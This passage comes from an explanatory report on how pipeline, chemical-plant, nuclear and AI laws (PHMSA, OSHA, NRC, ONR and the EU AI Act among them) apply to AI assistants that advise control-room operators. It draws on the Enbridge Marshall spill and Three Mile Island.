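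The operator had the authority to stop the flow at any time, but the NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice. He had gone beyond judging the alarm by proposing a cause and a remedy, and nobody looked for another explanation. There was evidence against column separation, since the terrain around Marshall did not favour it, leak alarms were rare on this line, and downstream pressure stayed close to zero. Enbridge's procedure called for an immediate shutdown after three signs of a leak, and three had appeared within five minutes of the rupture.

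An operator assistant that explains alarms does the same job as Enbridge's analyst, and it could easily make the same mistake of attributing a rupture's alarms to column separation. Staff accepted that explanation because they had often seen column separation, while few had ever seen a rupture. An assistant that searches past events for similar alarms would likewise find many column separations and few ruptures.

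### What the pipeline rules require

PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) created control-room rules seven months before the spill, but companies had until 2011 and 2012 to implement them. The rules for gas pipelines are in 49 CFR 192.631, and those for oil and other hazardous liquids are in 49 CFR 195.446.

The gas and liquids versions of the rule differ slightly. The liquids rule adopted all of an industry guide to SCADA displays, while the gas rule adopted only parts of it, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010). Liquids companies also had to verify safety-related alarm settings whenever they calibrated or changed the instruments.

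The table uses the current liquids rule, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control room management*. The right-hand column is inference.

| Duty of the pipeline company | What it would mean for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Check displays against field equipment after changes that affect safety | Check that each reading the assistant quotes comes from the instrument it names |
| Identify, every month, safety points that are off scan, have suppressed alarms, gave false alarms or have kept manual values too long | Give the assistant this list, and have a person confirm any alarm it calls false |
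| Review, at least yearly, how much activity reaches each operator | Count the assistant's messages and the time operators spend questioning it |
| Define the operator's authority in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | State in writing that the operator may stop the line whatever the assistant advises |
| Define the roles and qualifications of others who may direct or overrule the operator | Give the assistant no such authority |
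| Train operators together with the people they work with | Include the assistant in exercises |

Defining roles in writing may help the least. Enbridge's analyst had no formal authority to order anyone to restart the line, but the supervisor deferred to his expertise. Operators could likewise follow an assistant's suggestions even if the company labels it "advisory only".

Enbridge had trained its operators mostly one by one, with instructors playing the other roles, and the analysts and supervisors did not train with them. NTSB recommended that PHMSA require team training, and companies have had to provide it since January 2018. The rule requires exercises with other "individuals" who work with the operator, which probably means people only. But an exercise without the assistant would leave out a source of advice that operators may use on every shift. A useful exercise would have the assistant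 attribute signs of a simulated leak to a plausible, harmless cause and test whether the team still shuts the line down.

The rule also requires a company that departs from its control-room procedures to document that the departure was necessary for safe operation. A record that the assistant recommended it would hardly be enough. A further precaution is to keep drafts out of the documents the assistant searches. Otherwise the assistant could offer an operator the same unapproved extra time as the draft procedure at Marshall.

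Inspectors using the questions in PHMSA's *Gas Control Room Management* (2024) also check whether operators can readily access procedures in the control room. An assistant that finds the right page quickly should help a company pass, as long as operators can still open the procedures when the assistant is down.

### What chemical-plant rules require

In the United States, OSHA's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that involve more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals. The employer must have written procedures for each phase of operation, from start-up to emergency shutdown. The procedures must state the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them, and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Workers must have ready access to the procedures, and the employer must certify every year that they are current and accurate.

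A separator in a process under this rule should therefore already have a written procedure that gives the highest safe liquid level, warns that liquid could reach the compressor, and explains how to bring the level down. An operator who asks the assistant what to do next is asking for the contents of that procedure. This suggests that the safer design finds the approved text and displays it unchanged, because the employer can certify that text in advance, unlike steps a model composes when asked. The assistant can still add information the procedure lacks, such as the current valve position, if it keeps this visibly separate from the approved steps.

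The procedures must also specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for it. An assistant that suggests more diagnosis once those conditions are met contradicts the procedure, much as Enbridge's analyst did. The owner could prevent this with fixed software that recognises the shutdown conditions and then shows only the shutdown procedure. OSHA's rule does not require this safeguard, but it would be cheap. The rule's change-control duties also matter for updates to the assistant.

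European law puts more weight on the owner's case for safety. The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 says member states must require owners of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary against major accidents. Britain's COMAH regulations of 2015 implement this duty and still apply now that the country has left the EU. Under both, owners must be able to show the authorities that their measures are sufficient. Sites with the largest quantities also need a safety report and a safety management system with procedures for safe operation and alarm management.

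An assistant that explains alarms seems to belong in that system, and also in the safety report if it could affect a major accident. The owner would then have to show that the plant is still safe enough with the assistant in use, which would require measured rates for the separator calculation.

In Britain, HSE has said explicitly that most of the health and safety law it enforces applies whatever technology an employer uses. Employers must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates the statement to January 2026. An owner whose AI assistant advises operators on alarms would find it very hard to argue that no assessment is necessary.

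It is still not settled what a good assessment contains. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27 and eventually wants companies to manage AI risk like any other risk. It has also studied AI in process safety with support from the government's AI Security Institute. According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, an earlier HSE report drew on about 250 cases of AI use in the industries HSE regulates, including the control of industrial processes and decision support for maintenance.

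HSE's ThinkSHARP project is the most relevant to control-room operators. It investigates how cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work to a tool, affects their performance in major-hazard industries. An operator who always lets the assistant diagnose alarms may be slower to diagnose them alone when the assistant fails. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited people to take part in the project's survey in March. It covers engineering and safety professionals, so the results may not apply to operators.

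## What do nuclear regulators expect?

Among industries that run plants from control rooms, nuclear power has the longest record of regulating equipment that only informs operators. Many of these rules go back to an accident in which a control-room light misled the operators.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, as it was meant to. It then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut. The plant owner had added the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

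The operators had other evidence, a hot drain pipe beyond the valve, but they blamed the heat on a small leak they already knew about. They also cut back the emergency cooling water because another instrument suggested the system was almost full. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

If one of those operators had asked an AI assistant whether the relief valve was closed, the assistant would have found the same signal and might well have answered yes. A correct answer would have been that the control system had ordered the valve to close but no instrument confirmed its position. An assistant can give that answer only if its data labels distinguish commands from measurements. Fu and Gabriel's diagnosis of a turbine shutdown also depended on this distinction, because a valve's commanded and measured positions disagreed.

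### The safety parameter display

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every operating reactor to add a safety parameter display to its control room. NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983) describes a concise, continuous display, located near the operators, that lets them quickly judge whether the plant is safe. It must cover at least five things: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, the integrity of the cooling system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building.

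The NRC did not hold the display to the standards for safety equipment. The plant owner did not have to show that the display would survive an earthquake or keep working after any single component failed. The control room already had instruments that met the rules for safe operation, and the display only supplemented them.

To qualify for this lighter treatment, the owner had to isolate the display so that it could not interfere electrically with the safety systems' sensors and equipment. The owner also had to write procedures for judging the plant's safety with and without the display, and operators had to train for accidents both ways.

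Owners chose which measurements to show but had to justify the choice in a written safety analysis covering a wide range of events, including severe accidents. They could install the display without prior approval if it raised no new safety question and did not change the plant's technical specifications. The NRC reviewed the analysis afterwards and could order an owner to stop if it found a serious problem. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, a later history of these requirements, NRC staff found some design features unacceptable.

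The safety parameter display is the closest precedent for an operator assistant, and most of its conditions are easy to apply to one. An owner can isolate the assistant from the safety systems, keep the original instruments in view and train operators to manage without it. The written analysis is harder to produce for an assistant. An engineer can check whether a display's fixed set of measurements is enough to reveal a loss of cooling, but nobody can check in advance every answer that a language model might write.

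The display also left the choice of action to the emergency procedures, which the NRC was changing at the same time so that operators could follow them "without the need to diagnose specific events". If the core is losing cooling, operators restore cooling, whatever caused the loss. An assistant that starts by suggesting a cause brings back the diagnosis that these procedures were designed to avoid. It would be more useful for the assistant to track the five safety functions and leave diagnosis until the core is safe.

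### Three types of computer-based procedure

Reactor operators rely on written procedures, traditionally on paper, in normal operation and in emergencies. Software that replaces the paper can do anything from showing the text to operating equipment. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) describes three types of this software, taken from IEEE 1786, a human factors document from the engineers' association IEEE. It also proposes 13 guidelines of its own to fill gaps in the existing guidance. The right-hand column of the table lists some of these guidelines next to the type of software that first seems to need them.

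| Type | What the software does | What the owner should provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the procedure on a screen, with links between steps and documents | A list of all active procedures; protection of the text against accidental typing |
| 2 | Also shows live measurements within the steps, works out whether a step's conditions are met, and links to controls on a separate system | The logic behind each result, on demand; clear labels on any value that someone has overridden |
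| 3 | Also has built-in controls, and can run a predefined sequence of steps when the operator orders it | A lock that stops a second operator from accidentally reversing an action; a way to hand control to the next shift |

The NRC's reviewers also look at how much the software automates and how it interacts with the plant's control systems, so they have the most questions about Type 3 systems. Gertman and colleagues cited research suggesting that software that helps people make decisions should generally be less automated than software that gathers information, because failures in decision software can leave operators with a poorer understanding of the situation.

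Even the simplest type can crash or freeze in the middle of a procedure, which paper cannot do. Crews working on paper also call out each step and repeat it back, which helps them catch each other's slips. When each operator can read the plant's status from a screen, they may stop talking and lose that check. An assistant that answers one operator's typed question on that operator's screen carries the same risk. Showing the question and answer to the whole crew would reduce it.

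An assistant that finds and displays the right procedure resembles Type 1. If it also fills in the current readings and checks whether the next step applies, it resembles Type 2. Adding a button that carries out the step makes it Type 3. French N4 reactors have successfully used software that selects the procedure automatically, in a system first specified in the 1980s.

However, all three types start from a procedure that the plant owner has already approved, and none covers software that composes new steps. An owner who calls a chat assistant "Type 1" because it only displays text has misread the scheme. The consultancy Adelard's 2026 scale of AI autonomy is a more recent attempt to draw such distinctions.

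IEEE (2026) has since revised the document and changed it from a guide to a recommended practice, which in IEEE's terms means it now recommends a preferred approach instead of offering suggestions.

### Who may operate the reactor's controls

In the United States, the conditions of every reactor licence (10 CFR 50.54) forbid the plant owner to let anyone except a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls. Trainees may do so under a licensed operator's direct supervision. "Controls" here means only devices that directly affect the reactor's power level or the nuclear reaction. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the power level only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

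The NRC grants these licences to individuals who have passed its examination, so an assistant cannot hold one. The rule does not ban automation, since reactors have always had automatic shutdown systems. The NRC reviews those systems as part of the plant's design, and they act on fixed conditions. Software that determined when to move a control rod without relying on fixed conditions would be much harder to reconcile with the rule.

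An AI assistant that only gives advice is easier to fit within the rule, because the operator still moves the control. The rule establishes who acts and who is responsible, but it does not ensure that the operator thinks about the advice before acting on it.

The same regulation lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if protecting the public requires immediate action and no adequate alternative within the licence is apparent. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand. An assistant might suggest a departure, but it could not approve one. If it found no alternative in the documents, that would be weak evidence that none existed.

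Owners should check the current wording before relying on any of this. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described a further proposal in September.

### How IEC 61226 grades functions

Many countries outside the United States grade a nuclear plant's functions by their importance to safety, using the international standard IEC 61226 or a similar scheme. Engineers grade each function first, then the system that performs it.

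| Category | Role of the function |
|---|---|
| A | A principal role in preventing the accidents that the plant is designed to withstand from having unacceptable consequences |
| B | A role that complements category A functions |
| C | An indirect or supporting role |

Functions outside all three categories have no importance to safety. A higher category brings stricter requirements for design, software and testing. Unlike a SIL, a category is not tied to a target probability of failure, but under both schemes the requirements are stricter when more depends on the system. US practice has traditionally used a simpler division between "safety-related" equipment and all other equipment. The Three Mile Island investigators objected to such a sharp division and wanted the NRC to rank systems by their significance.

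An assistant that explains routine alarms would probably be in category C or in no category. Its category changes if the plant's safety case (the owner's documented argument that the plant is safe) relies on operators taking a particular action during an accident, and they need the assistant to know when to take it. The assistant is then as important to safety as the action. Owners would find it hard to justify a language model in that role, so operators need qualified instruments and an approved procedure for every such action.

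An assistant's safety category can also become out of date if operators gradually stop looking at the qualified instruments because the assistant is quicker. The assistant is then more important to safety than it was when the category was assigned. An owner can check for this in simulator exercises by noting which screens operators turn to first.

### What the regulators have decided about AI

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals for safety and leaves plant owners to show how they meet them. In its policy paper on AI, ONR (2024) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. It expects owners to use familiar safeguards, such as several layers of defence and an independent system that can take over. An owner may pass some of the governance work to a supplier but keeps the legal responsibility.

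The more safety relies on an AI system, the more fully its owner must explain it. Where the AI works alongside conventional measures that can control the risk, ONR asks the owner to show that a failure of the AI could not lead to a bad safety outcome. It expects a much fuller explanation if the AI performs a safety-critical function. As of April 2024, no civil nuclear site in Britain was using AI to deliver a critical safety function.

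An operator assistant may struggle to pass the lighter test, even though the test seems suited to advisory software. The owner has to show that neither a crash nor wrong advice could cause harm, and harm from wrong advice is far harder to rule out. If the assistant crashes, the operators carry on with their instruments and procedures. Wrong advice may lead them to misuse those same conventional measures, as when the separator's operator has the trip bypassed.

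ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for AI in September 2024, titled *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* describes them as high-level. They draw attention to security, data and consensus standards but set out no specific regulatory steps. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who leads the NRC's work to carry out its 2023 AI strategic plan, discussed the principles at an event co-hosted by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. He said that existing safety engineering principles, together with attention to human and organisational factors, were "a perfect starting point". He also said that there were few consensus standards to use.

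The NRC's most thorough work on the question is a review of its own rules, which it started in June 2023 and published in October 2024. The NRC examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. It concluded that the framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification or further guidance.

The Southwest Research Institute, which wrote the report, checked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 71 guides had potential gaps, which the institute sorted into eight categories. Several of these categories concern calculations, testing and software, and two matter most for the control room.

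Some guides imply that a person will perform a task that AI could now do. The regulations themselves conflict with AI less often, because most require an action without specifying who or what must do it. The licensed-operator rule is a clear exception.

The other is training and human factors. The institute thought that AI could change the operator's job. It found it unclear whether training should then cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems should have a switch that hands control back to the operator. An advisory assistant has no control to hand back, but operators who use it every day may lose practice at diagnosing faults. The NRC's old condition for the safety parameter display, that operators train both with and without it, is sensible for an AI assistant too.

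The institute also wanted AI systems to recognise inputs very different from their training data, to detect abnormal outputs and to stop errors from spreading. An assistant that did this would tell the operator when a pattern of alarms was unfamiliar, instead of offering the nearest match. Language models cannot yet do this reliably, so fixed software would have to compare the alarms with known patterns.

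### What has followed since the review

An NRC working group spent the next year considering how to fill the gaps. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented nine options in September 2025. The group preferred guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. Its least favoured options were new regulations, reliance on consensus standards, revising the existing guides one at a time, and making no change. It recommended that each technical area choose the form that suited it, starting with the areas where AI would be used first.

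By November 2026, the NRC had published little guidance that applicants could use. *Super Intelligence* (2026), an NRC web page whose title follows a September executive order that renamed AI across the government, lists the agency's accomplishments: a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan. It lists no guide to what applicants should submit for an AI system. The *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* mainly covers how the agency will use AI in its own work. The NRC's joint project with French and German experts also concentrates on regulators' use of language software, for example to classify reports of plant events.

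The NRC has moved faster on digital equipment in general. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that a November draft removes wording that seemed to prevent owners from making digital changes to reactor protection systems. The aim is to encourage more upgrades of the systems that matter most to safety. The draft could make modern control equipment easier to install, but it does not cover how to evaluate a language model.

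Meanwhile, US nuclear plants are already adopting AI. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum's report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer this year to integrate AI into their operations, and that most accepted. The main product is NIVA, an assistant that the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes NIVA as a tool for finding records across the industry's shared knowledge, and a sister product as searching a plant's own procedures and maintenance history.

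The project's aims go beyond searching records. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides from EPRI, includes "decision support" among them. Advising an operator during an accident is very different from searching records, but once most plants have the software, the owner's rules may be almost the only thing stopping an operator from asking it about a live alarm.

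### Are the existing rules enough?

Those who think so can point out that nuclear rules mostly concern what a function must achieve. If an owner has to show that operators can keep the core cool, it makes no difference whether their information comes from a dial, a display or a language model. Rules written for a particular kind of AI would also become outdated as the technology changes. ONR says that some people in the industry may have fixed ideas about what a regulator will accept, which can make them too cautious and limit the use of more effective solutions. Additional rules for AI might make them even more cautious.

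This argument is convincing on whether owners may use AI but weaker on what evidence they need. An owner who reads that a system must be explainable in proportion to its importance still doesn't know whether 40 or 4,000 test questions are enough, or whether any number of questions can replace simulator trials with operators. At the Stimson Center event, Dennis said that the regulations were flexible but that verifying that an AI system could be explained and interpreted was "more nuanced". His working group noted that without guidance, both the applicant and the evaluator find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

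Trial runs can reduce the uncertainty. ONR has tested outline safety cases for AI in a regulatory sandbox. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international project that has worked through a mock case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. Neither exercise sets a standard that an owner can cite in an application.

The case for more guidance under the present regulations is therefore stronger, and that guidance could be short. The NRC stated the basic requirements for the safety parameter display, an operator aid, in about two pages, including which safety standards it did not have to meet. A similar document for operator assistants could specify which uses need no review, which instruments must stay available and what tests with real operators the NRC expects. In the meantime, the working group's experience suggests that owners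 should talk to the NRC before they apply and share draft reports early.

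## Does AI law treat an operator's assistant as high-risk?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main general AI law that could apply to an operator assistant. It sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. A control-room assistant is usually high-risk only if it is a "safety component", a term the EU redefined in July 2026. Under the European Commission's current interpretation, many advisory assistants are not high-risk, but an assistant that explains alarms could be classified either way.

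### Which plants the EU rule covers

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heat or electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, also leave out oil pipelines and refineries, hydrogen production and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations. The gas plant with the separator could be covered, because the Commission counts the treatment of natural gas as part of gas supply.

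The Commission adds that the software is high-risk only if an EU member state has identified the plant's owner as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The same software can therefore be high-risk in one gas plant and not in another. Owners don't have to tell vendors about their status, since their contracts can require compliance with the high-risk rules.

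This condition is open to challenge. In point 2, "critical" describes only digital infrastructure. The directive also defines critical infrastructure as assets that an essential service needs, without mentioning the owner's status.

An assistant outside point 2 can still be high-risk under the Act's separate rule for regulated products, such as machinery and pressure equipment. The rule applies if the AI is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. The rule can cover software sold separately as an add-on. A plant-wide assistant is unlikely to be part of any single product, but an assistant that a compressor maker supplies with its machine might be.

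### What makes software a safety component

A component meets the Act's definition if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, efficiency or convenience. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

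The Omnibus also has a recital stating that systems intended solely for user assistance have no safety function, without limiting this to the "non-safety related aspects". Vendors of operator assistants are likely to quote it, but a recital is an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, and only the article is binding.

Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count.

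The Commission's draft is narrower because it covers only AI systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and perform one of six safety functions. The right-hand column applies these functions to the separator.

| Safety function in the draft | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm | Software spots an abnormal rise in the liquid level |
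| Detect a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect | Software warns that the outlet valve is wearing out |
| Prevent physical harm | Software blocks a restart while the level is abnormal |
| Control or limit possible harm | Software reduces the flow into the vessel |
| Mitigate the consequences of possible harm | Software triggers a safe stop |
| Control or supervise another system that performs a safety function | Software checks the trip's level sensor in real time |

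An advisory assistant could perform the two detection functions, and perhaps supervise the trip, without changing anything in the plant. But the European Commission excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" and have no direct protective function. It also considers whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

The classification depends heavily on the vendor's intended purpose for the assistant. The European Commission looks for that purpose in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose advertising promotes a high-risk use. If a vendor presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose may include them.

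The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online list of examples, refers readers to the draft. The draft predates the amended definition, so the final version will have to account for Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b).

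### Three assistants at the separator

Suppose the owner of the gas plant is a critical entity and is considering three assistants. One finds documents, one recommends emergency steps and one explains alarms.

The document finder, which retrieves the approved procedure for the high-level alarm and displays it unchanged, is the easiest case. The Commission's list of systems that are not high-risk includes AI that lets staff query a technical user guide for network maintenance, which is a very similar task.

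If an authority disagreed, the vendor could turn to Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The system has to meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
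- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Searching and indexing are standard examples of preparatory tasks. A vendor that relies on the exemption has to document its assessment before sale and register the system. If the document finder is one module of a larger assistant whose combined output materially influences decisions, the European Commission would assess the whole assistant, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing a product into harmless parts.

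The emergency assistant tells the operator to shut the separator's inlet immediately. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so it appears to meet the amended purpose test. Article 6(3) does not exempt the assistant, because the Commission regards a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role in the decision. Human involvement alone cannot take a system out of the high-risk class, even if the operator approves each step.

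The vendor could still argue that the operator, not the software, protects the plant, and that the automatic trip is a backup. This defence is weak because the software's whole purpose is to guide people through emergencies, and its advice could lead an operator to have the trip bypassed. An owner should plan to treat this assistant as high-risk.

The alarm explainer is the difficult case to classify. It tells the operator, for example, that the level is high because the outlet valve has stuck, but the written procedure determines the response. Two of the Commission's examples support opposite classifications.

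The high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in data from an electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. The excluded example analyses operating data from a gas pipeline to predict when it will need maintenance. The Commission excludes it because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently.

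Neither tool operates equipment, and the most sensible distinction between them is the kind of decision each supports. The grid tool helps people running the grid, who may have to shut part of it down, while the pipeline tool helps plan repairs. By that standard, the alarm explainer resembles the grid tool, because the operator uses it during an abnormal event and may decide whether to shut down based on its answer. But the Commission's stated reasons for excluding the pipeline tool also fit the explainer, which controls nothing and leaves the separator's trip independent.

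Further examples make it harder to tell which systems are high-risk. The Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage so that operators can switch loads in time. It also excludes one that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, reasoning that this only enriches the decision-making process. The anomaly detector is almost identical to the high-risk example, which also only supports decisions.

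The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to settle whether an operator's assistant is high-risk. A general description of what can cause a high level might count as preparatory, but a diagnosis of a current alarm is an evaluation of the case. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects the exemption to be of limited use for critical infrastructure because a system that directly protects it does more than the exemption allows.

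The vendor's description may therefore decide the classification. A vendor that offers the explainer for routine alarms, and keeps it away from alarms that the owner's safety analysis relies on, has a good case for exclusion from the high-risk category. But a vendor that promises in its brochure that the explainer will reduce accidents is describing a safety function.

### Should the safety component test be narrow?

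The main argument for a narrow test is proportionality. The EU amended the definition because the old wording could have classified more systems as high-risk than their risks justified. Almost anything an operator reads can influence safety. If that made a tool high-risk, an owner might have to put a simple search tool through the same process as software that shuts down a pipeline, and might keep a worse tool instead. Sector rules already require owners to control the risks of the tools they give operators.

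The Commission argues that a false prediction from the outage warning system does not itself cause an outage.

This argument covers false alarms but not missed alarms or false reassurance. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm system stopped giving alarms, and at Marshall the analyst gave false reassurance. Both failures kept people from acting in time, although neither the software nor the analyst operated any equipment.

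In its guidance on regulated products, the European Commission counts false negatives and other incorrect outputs as failures. It also states that an AI system can endanger people by preventing a protective response or by keeping a product in an unsafe state. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the failure test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

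The same definition applies to infrastructure, but under the draft's infrastructure section, a component counts as a safety component only if it performs one of the six functions, so the failure test has little effect. Article 6(1b), which the EU adopted after the draft came out, restates the test in binding law and makes the Commission's six-function limit harder to defend.

The draft is also inconsistent about whether a system has to be essential. It excludes a tool that predicts road maintenance partly because the traffic system can function without it. Yet under recital 55, a safety component is normally something the system can function without. The Commission classes software that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it notes that the bridges can be managed without the software and compares it to an emergency button.

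The backup argument is stronger. If the separator's trip will shut the inlet regardless of the explainer's answer, a wrong answer may cause little more than an unnecessary shutdown. Under the failure test, the Commission also requires a real danger, not just a theoretical possibility. But the argument fails if operators can have the trip bypassed based on the explainer's answer.

The narrow test is reasonable for routine alarms, but the objections to it are more convincing for alarms that the owner's safety analysis counts as protection layers. A wrong explanation of one of those alarms can weaken a safeguard the plant depends on. An owner could therefore classify the explainer by the most safety-critical alarm it covers and record the reasons in writing.

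### Duties and dates

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the plant owner. The owner takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This could happen if the owner bought the document finder and then instructed operators to ask it for emergency steps.

The owner may then need the original vendor's help. The vendor normally has to cooperate with the new provider, and the Omnibus specifies that this includes technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An owner that ignores such a restriction could have to prove without the vendor's help that the software complies.

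The provider of a high-risk assistant must manage the assistant's risks, control the quality of its data and document its design. The provider must also build in logging (Article 12), keep the logs it controls (Article 19), explain the assistant's output and limits to the owner (Article 13) and design the assistant for human oversight (Article 14). It must make the assistant accurate and secure, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment. The owner must assign competent people to oversee the assistant (Article 26(2)) and keep the logs that the owner controls (Article 26(6)).

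These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The infrastructure rules were originally due in August 2026. They cover an assistant already in service when they start to apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This could matter to a city-run waterworks. Replacing an assistant's language model might count as a significant design change, so an early installation may not remain outside the rules.

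Missing standards are one reason for the delay. A system that follows an EU harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

The AI Act places a lighter duty on owners of assistants that are not high-risk. They must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use the assistant, but they do not have to guarantee a particular level of it.

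### South Korea, Montana and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies AI as "high-impact" if it may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. The Act has no separate test for safety components, and its coverage of nuclear facilities differs from the EU's.

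Companies that develop high-impact AI, or provide products or services based on it, have duties covering risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision and documentation. A plant owner that only uses a purchased assistant may therefore not be directly responsible for them. An assistant for emergencies seems much more likely to have a significant effect on safety than one that finds documents. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm.

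Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies when a critical AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The company deploying the system must have a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. An assistant that only gives advice controls nothing, so it seems to fall outside this duty. The duty could apply if the owner later lets the assistant change a setpoint.

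California's SB 833, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed duties for state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure, not for every private plant owner. A person would have to monitor a covered AI system in real time, and review and approve any plan or action it proposed before anyone carried it out. This could cover an assistant that recommends steps, even if it isn't connected to the controls. Agencies can check the state's legislative record to see whether the proposal has become a legal duty.

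### NIST's profile and suppliers' terms

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. NIST is working on a profile that would adapt the framework to critical infrastructure. The profile could help owners in sectors that the EU's list leaves out, such as chemicals. It would not bind them by itself, but Montana's law shows how a voluntary NIST framework can become part of a legal duty.

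An AI supplier's usage terms can bind a plant owner sooner than any of these laws, because they apply through the contract. For example, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

An operator who reads the assistant's advice, checks it against the instruments and decides what to do would appear to satisfy such a term, but an assistant that acts on its own would not. The policy did not specify how thorough the review must be, so compliance is weak evidence that the oversight works.

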